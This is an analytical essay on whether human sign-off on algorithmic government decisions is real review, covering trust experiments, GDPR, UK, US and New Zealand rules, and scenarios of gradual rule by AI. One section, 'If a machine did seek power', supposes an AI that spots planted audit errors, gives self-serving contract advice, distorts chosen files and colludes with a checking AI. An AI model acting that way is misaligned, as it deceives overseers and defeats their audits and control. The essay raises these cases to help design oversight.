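Some people seem to prefer AI to a human decision-maker when a decision goes against them. Choi and Chao's *For me or against me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 people on decisions that organisations made about them. When the decision was unfavourable, participants thought AI was fairer than a human and reacted less negatively, because they saw AI as unemotional. Reminders that AI can be biased weakened the effect. Who made the decision mattered less when it was favourable.

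But an unfavourable outcome cannot be the whole explanation. The daycare letter in Henning and Langenbach's study was a refusal, and participants still preferred the signed version, even when both versions explained the case. They were judging a letter to somebody else, whereas participants in Choi and Chao's experiments and the Health Code study were judging decisions about themselves. Perhaps people like to see others get a human decision but, when they are rejected themselves, find it less insulting coming from a machine. This is a guess, and some evidence counts against it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants which procedures they would want for themselves and which for the public, and found no apparent difference, though those participants did not know whether they would win or lose.

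The amount of judgment a task needs also matters. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Rosanna Nagtegaal in which public employees thought it fairer for humans to handle complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and for algorithms to handle simple ones. By that logic, people might accept software that adds up Keller's deposits but want a person to decide whether she meant to hide them.

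Suspicion of officials can make a machine more attractive even in a democracy. In Susan Miller and Lael Keiser's experiment on traffic enforcement, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black people were underrepresented in the local force. Because the researchers chose which picture participants saw, this is stronger evidence about the effect of suspicion than the group differences in China. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd, explains why their participants rated human police decisions so low, but they did not test this.

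### Does trust pass between an institution and its machine?

The table suggests that distrust of the police carries over only partly to police software, so a machine's standing may not come entirely from the institution that uses it. People rated human decisions 0.64 points lower on average for the police than for the school board, but machine decisions only 0.20 points lower. This is weak evidence, because a body search is also more intrusive than a school application. A proper test would keep the software and the decision the same and change only the institution's reputation, which none of these experiments did.

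People probably place some of their trust in the machine itself. In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) surveyed 610 people and found that those who trusted automation in general were more willing to defer to AI. They recruited respondents through computer science courses and respondents' contacts, and the correlation does not show that trust caused the deference.

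There is better evidence that using AI affects trust in the institution. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in Britain descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some read how officials do the work now, and others read how AI could do it and what the practical benefits would be. The second group trusted government more on average (3.71 compared with 3.21), but they also felt more strongly that people were losing control over government, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

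The gain in trust may come from the better service rather than the AI, since no group read about officials achieving the same improvements. A welfare agency that halved its waiting times by hiring clerks might gain just as much trust.

Other participants read about the same benefits along with one of three risks. These were that government would become unable to manage without AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Reading about any of these risks lowered trust in government below the level among participants who read about human officials. Among those who read about dependence on AI, 81.6% felt a loss of control, compared with 45.4% of those who read about officials. Between 66% and 71% of people warned of a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

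Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success" because efficient systems win support at first, then lose it as people learn what the government has given up. In their experiment, warnings reduced support within minutes, but public opinion may not follow the same course over several years, since people may get used to the systems or forget the warnings. The experiment also included no warning about human officials whose decisions nobody could understand or challenge, so some of the lost support may be a reaction to bad administration in general.

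None of these experiments followed people through a real failure. After the UK's grading algorithm failed in 2020, the public blamed the government, but that anger doesn't show how much trust the government lost or for how long. In China, a well-known nationalist commentator warned that misuse of the health codes could damage the legitimacy of the government's pandemic policy, according to Thornton. Yet *Making sense of algorithms* found that the Chinese public's views of the health code app unexpectedly strengthened the state's legitimacy, because people judged the app as part of the national and global fight against the disease. An institution that people believe has a good record may therefore keep its legitimacy when a machine fails, though nobody has measured how good the record must be.

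### Acceptance without right

Unlike a constitutional court, most citizens cannot examine whether an official had the power to decide. Engel (2026) argues in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that they rely instead on signals such as how an office treated them or someone close to them.

Some of these signals carry almost no information. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, adding a statement that the authority had applied the relevant regulations raised the rating of a signed letter by about 0.4 points and that of an automated letter by about 0.3. These increases are not much smaller than the average advantage of a signed letter over an automated one. Yet the statement contained no details about the case, and an authority that had broken the regulations could have printed it too.

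People may also reject a decision that an authority made properly. Parents rated the daycare refusal less fair than people without children did, although both groups read the same letters. An agency that decided properly could still get lower ratings for honestly saying that software had made the decision than for having a clerk sign an unread file.

Perceived fairness is still worth measuring, because people who think an authority treats them fairly are more likely to cooperate with it and obey the law. But fairness ratings are a poor test of whether a review is real. Keller's agency could probably improve its ratings by adding the clerk's name and a sentence about regulations to every letter, at almost no cost. Giving the clerk fifteen minutes to look into the deposits would cost far more, and people surveyed after reading only the letter would not be able to tell whether the clerk had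 done so.

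## Can the law tell a real review from a formality?

Many laws protect people only from decisions made without a human, so an organisation can sometimes remove the protection by having an employee sign off on each decision. Suppose Ruth Keller's agency handles 10,000 proposed suspensions a year. If the software suspended payments alone, data protection law in much of Europe would require the agency to tell claimants so and usually to offer them a human review. If a clerk's ninety-second check counts as human involvement, the agency avoids those duties with 250 hours of clerical work a year, compared with the 2,500 hours that fifteen-minute checks would take. Keller would still have her ordinary right of appeal, but people turned down by an employer or lender often have no similar right.

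Regulators have known for years that a review can be a formality, and most of the tests now in use are meant to exclude sign-offs that make no difference. The tests vary in what an organisation has to prove and in whether anyone outside it checks.

### Token gestures under Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which was at issue in the *SCHUFA* case, gives people a right against serious decisions "based solely on automated processing". Britain kept the article after leaving the EU. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* explained that a process is solely automated only if it has "no human involvement". Taken literally, that would remove the right whenever a person clicked once to approve a decision.

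Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and a "token gesture" is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

A dispute over Uber drivers shows how much a court's view of a human review can depend on evidence of what the reviewers did. Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that specialist staff had reviewed the cases. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 an appeal court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

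Those drivers had a union behind them, but most people have less help. The regulation entitles people to an account of the logic behind a solely automated decision, but without that account they can seldom tell that the decision was solely automated. Keller's letter doesn't mention software, so it would give her no reason to ask.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right with a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are lawful. The list keeps the present grounds of contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. But it would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The 2018 guidelines make that hard to argue now.

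The proposal would change when companies may automate, not what counts as human involvement. It might even reduce sham reviews, since a lender that can openly automate has less reason to pay someone to approve decisions without reviewing them. But more people would face decisions that no human had considered. The proposal needs approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, to become law. The separate Digital Omnibus amendment to the AI Act, in force since July 2026, did not change Article 22.

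### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has already replaced the article. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The rule and a police version of it, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), took full effect on 5 February 2026.

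The Act also loosened the rules for decisions that fail the test. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform people, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An employer therefore risks less by admitting that it automates decisions, but it can still avoid the safeguards by passing off a nominal sign-off as a review.

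Parliament set a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. Keller's clerk would pass that test by having a "refuse" button, even if the clerk never used it. The Act also lets a minister specify cases that do or do not have meaningful human involvement, subject to a vote in Parliament. A future government could use this power to close a loophole, or to classify a kind of sign-off as meaningful because it finds that convenient.

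ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator's draft guidance from March, is more demanding. Reviewers should understand the system's logic and limitations, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion to change the outcome before it affects anyone. They should review the decision about every person, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. Organisations should also record how the human took part.

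The draft has a gap that could matter in welfare cases. It says that a system does not make an automated decision if it only applies a rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's system that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. But Robodebt also applied a rule set by people when it divided a yearly income into equal fortnights. The draft covers software that evaluates a benefit claim through profiling, but it is less clear whether it would cover a fixed formula that is simple and wrong.

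The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026), and no final version of the guidance seems to have appeared. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice.

The ICO has good reason to want clearer rules. It reports that most of the more than 30 employers it spoke to about recruitment software thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that employers were using the tools alone to make decisions. In a separate survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment staff, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

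This makes the official figures on automation hard to trust. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which only 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making. The ICO infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But firms that mistake a nominal sign-off for a human decision would also report none. The same document reports that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, but this self-reported figure does not show how many errors they catch.

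### America's "principal basis" rule

US federal agencies work under a different standard, based on how much a decision depends on the AI's output. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to apply safeguards to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must test the system before using it and assess its likely effects, among other duties. If it doesn't meet these requirements, it must stop using the system.

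On paper this avoids the problem of the added signature, because OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OMB also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but an agency official can rebut the presumption by documenting that a particular use does not meet the definition. The official sends the documentation to the agency's own chief AI officer and the agency publishes a summary, but nobody outside the agency has to agree.

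The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used this exemption heavily. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that the department listed as high-impact in January, and another 46 that it presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Many of those 46 belonged to its immigration and border agencies. For most of them, DHS explained that the AI only supported decisions. FedScoop later reported that the border agency had since downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explaining why.

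One exempted tool is ELITE, supplied by the data company Palantir. It uses generative AI to extract information from documents such as warrants and criminal records. DHS argues that it produces only "normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. That is a fair defence if officers already know whom they want and use the tool only to format the address. But *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes immigration agents using the app to map potential deportation targets in an area. If the map determines which homes they visit, the addresses alone can have serious consequences for the people living there.

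Froude also objects to the exemption for surveillance towers on the border. The towers' software detects people and vehicles and alerts agents, and DHS maintains that it "merely alerts". That claim is reasonable for arrests, since an agent still has to find the person and decide what to do. It is much weaker for where agents go, which the alerts largely determine because agents cannot watch the whole border themselves. As with ranked benefit claims, the human decision comes after the software has selected whom to look at.

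Froude goes further and argues that nobody can review an AI output independently after seeing it. This is too strong, because child-abuse screeners in Allegheny County resisted miscalculated scores. Even without that claim, the exemption can be criticized for its loose wording. When an earlier rule used the same phrase, "a principal basis," Just Security argued that such a basis need only be an important factor, not the main one. DHS seems to take the phrase to mean nearly the only factor.

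Labeling a system high-impact does not guarantee protection either. DHS did apply the label to Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people by their faces and fingerprints. Agents had been using the app since May 2025, but in January 2026 its impact assessment was unfinished and people had no process for contesting a result. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements.

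In August 2026, the government's personnel office interpreted the same phrase much more strictly for federal hiring. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, calls the test "functional, not formal". An official who reads an applicant's documents and reaches an independent conclusion supplies the basis for the decision. The AI's output is the basis if officials only ratify it, whatever the procedure looks like, or if their written reasons for rejecting someone merely restate the AI's.

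This is probably the clearest official account of nominal sign-off so far, but it covers hiring, not immigration enforcement, OMB's own memo overrides it in any conflict, and applicants cannot enforce it in court. Kupor wants agencies to adopt AI partly to hire people faster, within 80 days on average. But an official who reads every application in full saves little time by using a summary, so an agency in a hurry has a reason to skip the reading that keeps the tool exempt.

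### New Zealand's way out of the standard

New Zealand's welfare ministry defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement". Under its standard in the New Zealand Gazette, the ministry must assess a planned system for bias. If it cannot remove or sufficiently reduce the bias, it must add substantial human involvement, and the decision then no longer counts as automated. It can do the same if monitoring finds a problem after launch.

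The standard applies only to automated decisions. A system with persistent bias can therefore fall outside the standard because of that bias, along with the decisions that clerks take over from it. The specific duties to monitor the system, explain its role to claimants and publish details of its use would no longer apply, although people could still appeal under the ordinary law. The ministry cited this rule as a safeguard in the disclosure statement on New Zealand Legislation, when explaining why automation should not disadvantage Māori, whom it had not consulted on the proposals.

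The rule's aim is sensible, since people ought to take over where software is unfair, but a clerk who sees one file at a time is badly placed to detect bias. Suppose a system wrongly flags 4% of Māori claimants and 2% of everyone else. Each wrong flag looks the same on the screen, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of cases. In the American résumé experiment, people who saw biased recommendations mostly adopted the bias. The standard does not define "substantial" or require the ministry to test whether adding clerks makes the results fairer. Keeping the standard's monitoring duties in force after a human joins the process could fix much of this.

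### A duty that applies with or without a signature

The EU's AI Act gives organisations less to gain from simply having a person sign off on a decision. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include many that assess benefit claims, job applicants and borrowers.

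The Act does exempt systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow preparatory task. DHS's argument about ELITE is similar. But the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so the Act would cover software that scored Keller's risk of fraud, even if a clerk approved every suspension.

Article 14 is mainly about what overseers are able to do. A supplier could provide a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias, and the agency could still give its clerks ninety seconds per file. The article is most specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for policing and border control. Two checkers may still not help much if both compare the same blurred photograph with the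 same lookalike, as the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit suggests.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

### A checklist for reviewers

The tests overlap enough to form a working checklist. The requirements that reviewers have authority and competence come from the European guidelines, and the requirement for independent information is clearest in Kupor's memo. In 2019 the UK regulator added that reviewers must be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the system (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). The requirement for enough time and the use of planted errors to test reviewers come mostly from research on how reviewers behave.

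| What to check | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Authority | Written power to change the result before it takes effect, and examples of its use |
| Competence | Training in the task and in the system's known mistakes |
| Time | Minutes spent per file, compared with how long a proper check takes |
| Independent information | Access to the original records, and logs showing that reviewers open them |
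| No penalty for disagreeing | Targets and appraisals that do not count overrides against staff |
| Records of planted errors | The share of known mistakes that reviewers catch |

A high mark on one line cannot make up for a failure on another.

One of the ICO's case studies is a good test of the list. An employer's software marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every applicant's score and answers and has been trained to review them all. In practice, the manager reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red rejections are solely automated.

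This manager seems to have enough authority and has access to independent information, and the training is at least a start on competence. An auditor who looked only at the job description and the training records might pass the process. It fails because the manager has too little time. If there are 300 red applications and each takes four minutes to read, the manager needs 20 hours, and the employer probably bought the software to save that time. The auditor should also ask what happens to a manager who takes those 20 hours and fills the post a week late.

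An employer could test fairly easily whether a manager's reviews are real by planting errors. It could take ten strong applications from earlier rounds, mark them red and count how many the manager rescues. A manager who normally caught half of such mistakes would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tests. If the manager missed all ten, the employer would have to make time for real reviews or admit that software rejects the red candidates and give them the legal safeguards for automated decisions. The second option may well be better for applicants than a quick glance that counts as a review.

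None of the legal tests above requires such a measurement. The 2019 advice comes closest because it asks organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the machine and cannot show that they really assessed the cases. But even careful reviewers will routinely agree with an accurate machine, and reviewers can copy their written reasons from one file to the next.

### Green's case for public justification

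Ben Green thinks that better rules for individual reviewers would not fix the underlying problem. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the research does not support this. The policies also do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and leaving front-line staff to answer for the systems' mistakes.

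Green would move the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using any algorithm for this kind of decision before adopting one. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that the oversight works. The agency could go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved the justification. Keller's agency would have to publish a trial of its clerks and software working together. If the trial showed that review lowered the error rate only from 10% to 8.9%, as in the first of the two imaginary offices, the agency could hardly present its clerks as the main safeguard.

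The cost of such trials is a serious objection. A national agency can test a few hundred clerks on old files, but a small town might have only two clerks. Towns that buy the same software could share evidence about its accuracy. Evidence about reviewers is harder to share, because clerks may perform well in a town that gives them fifteen minutes per case and badly in one that gives them ninety seconds. A reasonable compromise would be to require full trials only for decisions that can deprive people of their income, home or liberty.

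Delay can also hurt people. Kupor complains that agencies may be losing efficiency and quality by not adopting AI. In the Los Angeles debt cases, overworked staff were approving claims that they should have refused, and an AI assistant helped law students do better. A long approval process for such an assistant would leave defendants with the faulty human check. Green's proposal places its burden on the new system, so a fair version would also require publishing the error rate of whatever that system replaces. Agencies could collect the evidence through small pilots, which OMB already exempts from some of its requirements. But a pilot that never ends would become another way around the rules.

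Public approval may also become a formality. New Zealand's Parliament passed the 2026 welfare Act without taking public submissions, according to CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026). The country's Human Rights Commission warned that skipping the usual committee stage removed a critical chance to test the safeguards. Green's scheme would need reviewers with enough time, information and power to refuse, all of which Keller's clerk lacks.

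Other critics would defend the human in the loop for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, points out that a person may be there to protect someone's dignity or to justify a decision, as well as to correct errors. Keller might want to explain her sister's loan to somebody who can understand what it is like to run out of rent money, even if the agency's software was already very good at recognising family loans.

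This is a strong argument for a hearing, but it gives little support to the sign-off in her file. The clerk never spoke to her, and she did not know the clerk existed. Green's proposal is also compatible with hearings, since an agency could justify its software publicly and still let claimants talk to an official who can reverse the result. The 250 hours that Keller's agency spends on ninety-second approvals would be enough for 500 half-hour conversations, one for every twenty people it proposes to suspend. To use them well, the agency would have to hold them before it stopped anyone's payments and mention the software in its letters.

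## How could borrowed authority turn into rule by AI in practice?

Ruth Keller's agency could still take back everything it has handed to its software. The minister could cancel the contract, and clerks who remember how to check a claim could start doing it again. Under de facto AI rule, institutions keep formal authority but can no longer in practice refuse, replace or correct the machines that decide. Keller would still get letters in the agency's name, vote in elections and have a right of appeal, but the agency could not in practice overrule the software if it disagreed.

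### Three tests

An agency can check how close it is to this state with three practical tests.

| Test | What Keller's agency could try | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can it refuse the machine's answer? | Plant known errors among the clerks' files | Clerks miss nearly all of them, or managers ignore those they catch |
| Can it do the work without the machine? | Switch the software off in one office for a month | Claims pile up, or decisions get much worse |
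| Can it take the power back? | Return one type of decision to clerks permanently | The contract, the law or a lack of trained staff prevents it |

Failing one test does not amount to rule by AI. No bank could settle its customers' payments by hand, yet nobody thinks payment software rules the bank, because managers can still correct or replace it. South Africa's social security agency fails the second test by the government's own account, but courts can still order it to change how it checks grant applications.

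*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts most weight on the third test. It treats the permanent loss of the means to revise such arrangements as the existential danger, rather than every transfer of a task from people to AI. An agency that needs a year to retrain its clerks has a serious but temporary problem.

### How an agency could drift there

Nobody has to choose this outcome. An agency could reach it in five steps, each of which would probably look sensible at the time.

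Borrowed authority starts to turn into rule by AI when software proposes more decisions than officials have time to review carefully. Suppose Keller's agency spends 2,500 hours a year reviewing 10,000 proposed suspensions, or fifteen minutes each. A new version of the software checks bank records every month instead of once a year and produces 120,000 proposals. The same hours now allow 75 seconds each, even though the clerks are as careful as before and the software works as intended. The evidence for this step is strong, since Robodebt soon sent more letters than its officers could have reviewed.

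Next, the staff who could do the work leave. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". According to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, he wanted AI agents to do the work and report back. He would give them minimal privileges and let them run without a human in the loop only where the agency managed risk well and had analysed its networks.

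Rojas was speaking as an IT official and was not discussing decisions on benefits, and an adviser from the customs agency defended human oversight at the same event. The cuts had also come first, so AI did not create the gap it was filling. Rojas's remark still shows that agencies can lose reviewers to budget cuts even when officials see the risks. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, said an agency must keep the expertise to say "that's not right".

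In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect some of this expertise to disappear before any machine replaces it. If people think that software will soon do a job, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to train them. This is plausible, but no study seems to have followed a benefits office after automation and measured whether its staff could still do the work.

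### Software that frames the options and writes the reasons

In the third step, software limits what officials can consider and record. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how this works at the US Social Security Administration. Examiners who make the first decision on a disability claim must use a program called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It takes them through the five stages of the legal test in a series of screens with required fields. It then turns their answers into a standard explanation, which becomes the agency's official account of the decision and a key part of what judges read if the claimant appeals.

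Reasoning that the clerk cannot enter on the screens therefore never reaches the court, and the judge cannot tell that the software left it out. Suppose Keller's clerk must classify her deposits as "wages", "self-employment" or "other income". The clerk believes the money was a loan but picks "other income", the nearest option. A judge would later read that an official had examined the deposits and found them to be income.

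The agency once reconfigured eCAT so that examiners could not inadvertently base a decision on a particular rule, but it did not amend the regulation. The change may well have prevented mistakes, and Talbert does not identify a claimant who lost because a screen was missing. Still, the example shows that an agency can change how a legal standard works in thousands of cases by changing a form. Talbert would require public notice of important changes when a system is compulsory, limits lawful reasoning and shapes the record that courts review.

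*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes the shift to rule by AI as an old pattern, in which a ruler keeps the throne while the secretariat takes control by deciding what to report, where to send it and how to draft the reply. It cites Robodebt as an example, arguing that the automated system shielded the Cabinet from the harm the system was doing. But it was officials who kept the legal problem from ministers and the Ombudsman, and people can mislead a government with or without software.

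### Machines that check machines, and rules that suit them

In the fourth step, an agency with too few clerks to review its files asks a second AI system to check the first. Kulveit and colleagues predict that human review of government AI may come to depend on more AI, but they do not document a case. None of the welfare and police scandals involved one AI system approving another's decisions about people. The closest evidence is a plan the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 for AI to help run government services and "even evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*).

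An agency may be tempted to have a second AI system, rather than a clerk, review the first system's decisions. Suppose the first system errs in 10% of cases. The second would make half of those errors itself, so it misses them, but it catches 80% of the rest. That leaves errors in 6% of cases, while a hurried clerk who catches one error in five leaves 8%. The second system is better on average, but most of the remaining errors are ones that neither system can detect, such as mistaking every family loan for income. If no person checks a sample of cases, the agency may never learn that these errors exist.

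Finally, the agency rewrites its rules to suit the system. The Emirati plan covers half of government sectors, services and operations within two years, and involves "redesigning government policies, processes, and procedures based on AI capabilities". The government will assess ministers on how quickly they adopt the new standards, which gives them little reason to report that a service works better without AI.

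Simpler rules can help everyone, partly because clear conditions often make benefits easier to claim. But a rule change can make a wrong result legally correct. If software often mistakes loans for income, parliament could amend the benefits act to count any large deposit as income. The software's error rate would fall, but Keller would still lose her rent money, and the clerk would no longer have grounds to refuse. South Africa's disputed grant regulations moved partly in this direction by authorising the bank checks.

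### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar argument to whole societies. They hold that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

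A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police. It therefore has reason to educate them, keep them reasonably content and give them some say. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, so a government cannot safely turn on the population they come from. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the military loyal. Their citizens take less part in politics because they pay little tax.

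If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, the state could fund itself by taxing their output and rely less on taxes from citizens, as some oil-rich states do. Automated security forces would not refuse orders, and AI-written law might become too complex for people to use without more AI. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, crime might fall and services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing law meant. In the more extreme version, the state would pursue its own survival and treat citizens as an inconvenience.

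They also doubt that one part of society can easily rescue another. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would protect people who have lost their jobs, but they would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on their work.

The links in this argument differ in how much they require of the technology.

| Link | Does it need more capable AI? | Why |
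|---|---|---|
| Officials approve results they cannot check | No | Fixed formulas and short deadlines are enough |
| Software shapes the record that courts read | No | Compulsory screens are enough |
| Politicians rely on AI to draft and interpret law | Little, if at all | Language models already do both, so it depends mostly on how governments use them |
| The state can do without soldiers and police | Probably | Machines would have to replace people in physical work as well as in surveillance |
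| The state can do without taxes on people's work | Probably | AI would have to replace most paid work, not just assist with it |

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Only the last two links depend heavily on that assumption, so a welfare agency could fail all three tests even if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

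The comparison with oil states also has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, but governments court them because they vote. Both examples suggest that established democratic rights can survive without economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those rights exist in countries that still need most other people to work. No historical case can settle this, because every state so far has depended on many people's work.

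*Gradual Disempowerment* bases much of its argument on competition, predicting that those who keep humans involved will lose to those who do not. Firms and armies do face that danger, but Keller's agency has no rival that could take its claimants. The pressure on it comes from a budget that parliament sets. Even for firms, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that law will be a key means of keeping people in important decisions despite competition. If every bank must employ loan officers, no bank loses customers to a cheaper rival by employing them. States have no common legislature to impose such a rule on them, so the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is strongest for defence. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the wider process.

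### If a machine did seek power

None of these steps requires a machine to want anything. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment "without any coordinated power-seeking", and in Keller's agency the main causes would be pressure from the budget office and the backlog.

A system that tried to keep its position would make every test less reliable. It might recognise which errors were planted and handle those well, while giving misleading advice about whether the agency should renew its contract. It could write persuasive reasons for its proposals, or make the clerks' work look worse than it was. A second AI system would offer little protection if the two cooperated.

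Ordinary audits catch errors that are common enough to appear in a sample. If a system distorted one file in a thousand, an audit of 100 random files would miss the problem about nine times in ten. Honest mistakes at that rate might do little harm, but a system that chose which files to distort could concentrate on the few that affected its own future. To take power back, the agency would need more than staff, because the system might resist. It would need records, communications and an off switch that the system could not influence, all in place before the conflict began.

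### A minister, a cabinet adviser and a board member

Three governments have given AI systems titles that sound like rule by AI. Their legal powers are much smaller.

| System | Title | Legal power | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | "Minister" for AI | None of its own | The decrees behind it remain in force |
| National AI System, United Arab Emirates | Advisory member of the cabinet and federal boards | Advice only | In use since January 2026, according to a trade newsletter |
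| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Voting member of the sovereign fund's board | One vote, on disputed legal grounds | A pilot |

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced Diella, an animated AI figure, in September 2025 as a minister who would handle public procurement and rid it of corruption. It later gave a "speech" in parliament, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The actor whose face and voice it uses has sued the government, saying she agreed to their use only for an assistant on a public services website.

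The president's decrees had made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament argued that this created a ministry without a legal basis. The Constitutional Court rejected their challenge on 8 October 2026 and left the decrees in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026).

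The opposition lost partly because the court found that Diella held little power. Its reasons, published in November, described Diella as a platform for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no seat in the cabinet, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The court said that AI cannot create or transfer public powers, and that the official who holds a power by law remains responsible for its use. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

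The Emirati system analyses decisions and gives technical advice to the cabinet, the boards of federal bodies and government companies, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that it has been in use on federal boards since January 2026, but how often ministers follow its advice is not public. The system has less formal power than the agents in the same government's two-year plan, which have no titles but are meant for "autonomous execution and decision-making".

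Kazakhstan's case is the hardest to classify. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced that SKAI, an AI system, had joined the sovereign wealth fund's board as an independent director with voting rights. But under Kazakh company law, a director "may only be a natural person", as the lawyer Ospanov (2025) notes in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*. The fund replied that a separate law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov answers that this law covers who elects directors and does not change who may be one. People must also load SKAI's documents and sign any postal ballot for it, although directors may not delegate their duties. Ospanov advises investors to seek compensation clauses in case a court overturns a decision in which SKAI took part.

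The fund has since described SKAI's role more modestly. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members at the end of 2025, but not as one of the four independent directors. A draft listing document for the state railway company, published by the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX) in 2026, calls SKAI an "additional member on a pilot basis". The government can end any director's term early.

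If all seven human directors vote, SKAI's vote can matter only when they split four to three, and then it can only produce a tie. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would also write its prompts, which the public would never see. SKAI probably has more influence through the information it prepares. It analyses the board's decisions since 2008 and the whole investment portfolio, and the fund wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions across its companies within two years, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*. But the board considered only 79 matters in 21 meetings in 2025, so its directors, unlike Keller's clerk, should have time to read the original documents.

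### The case that authority can always be recalled

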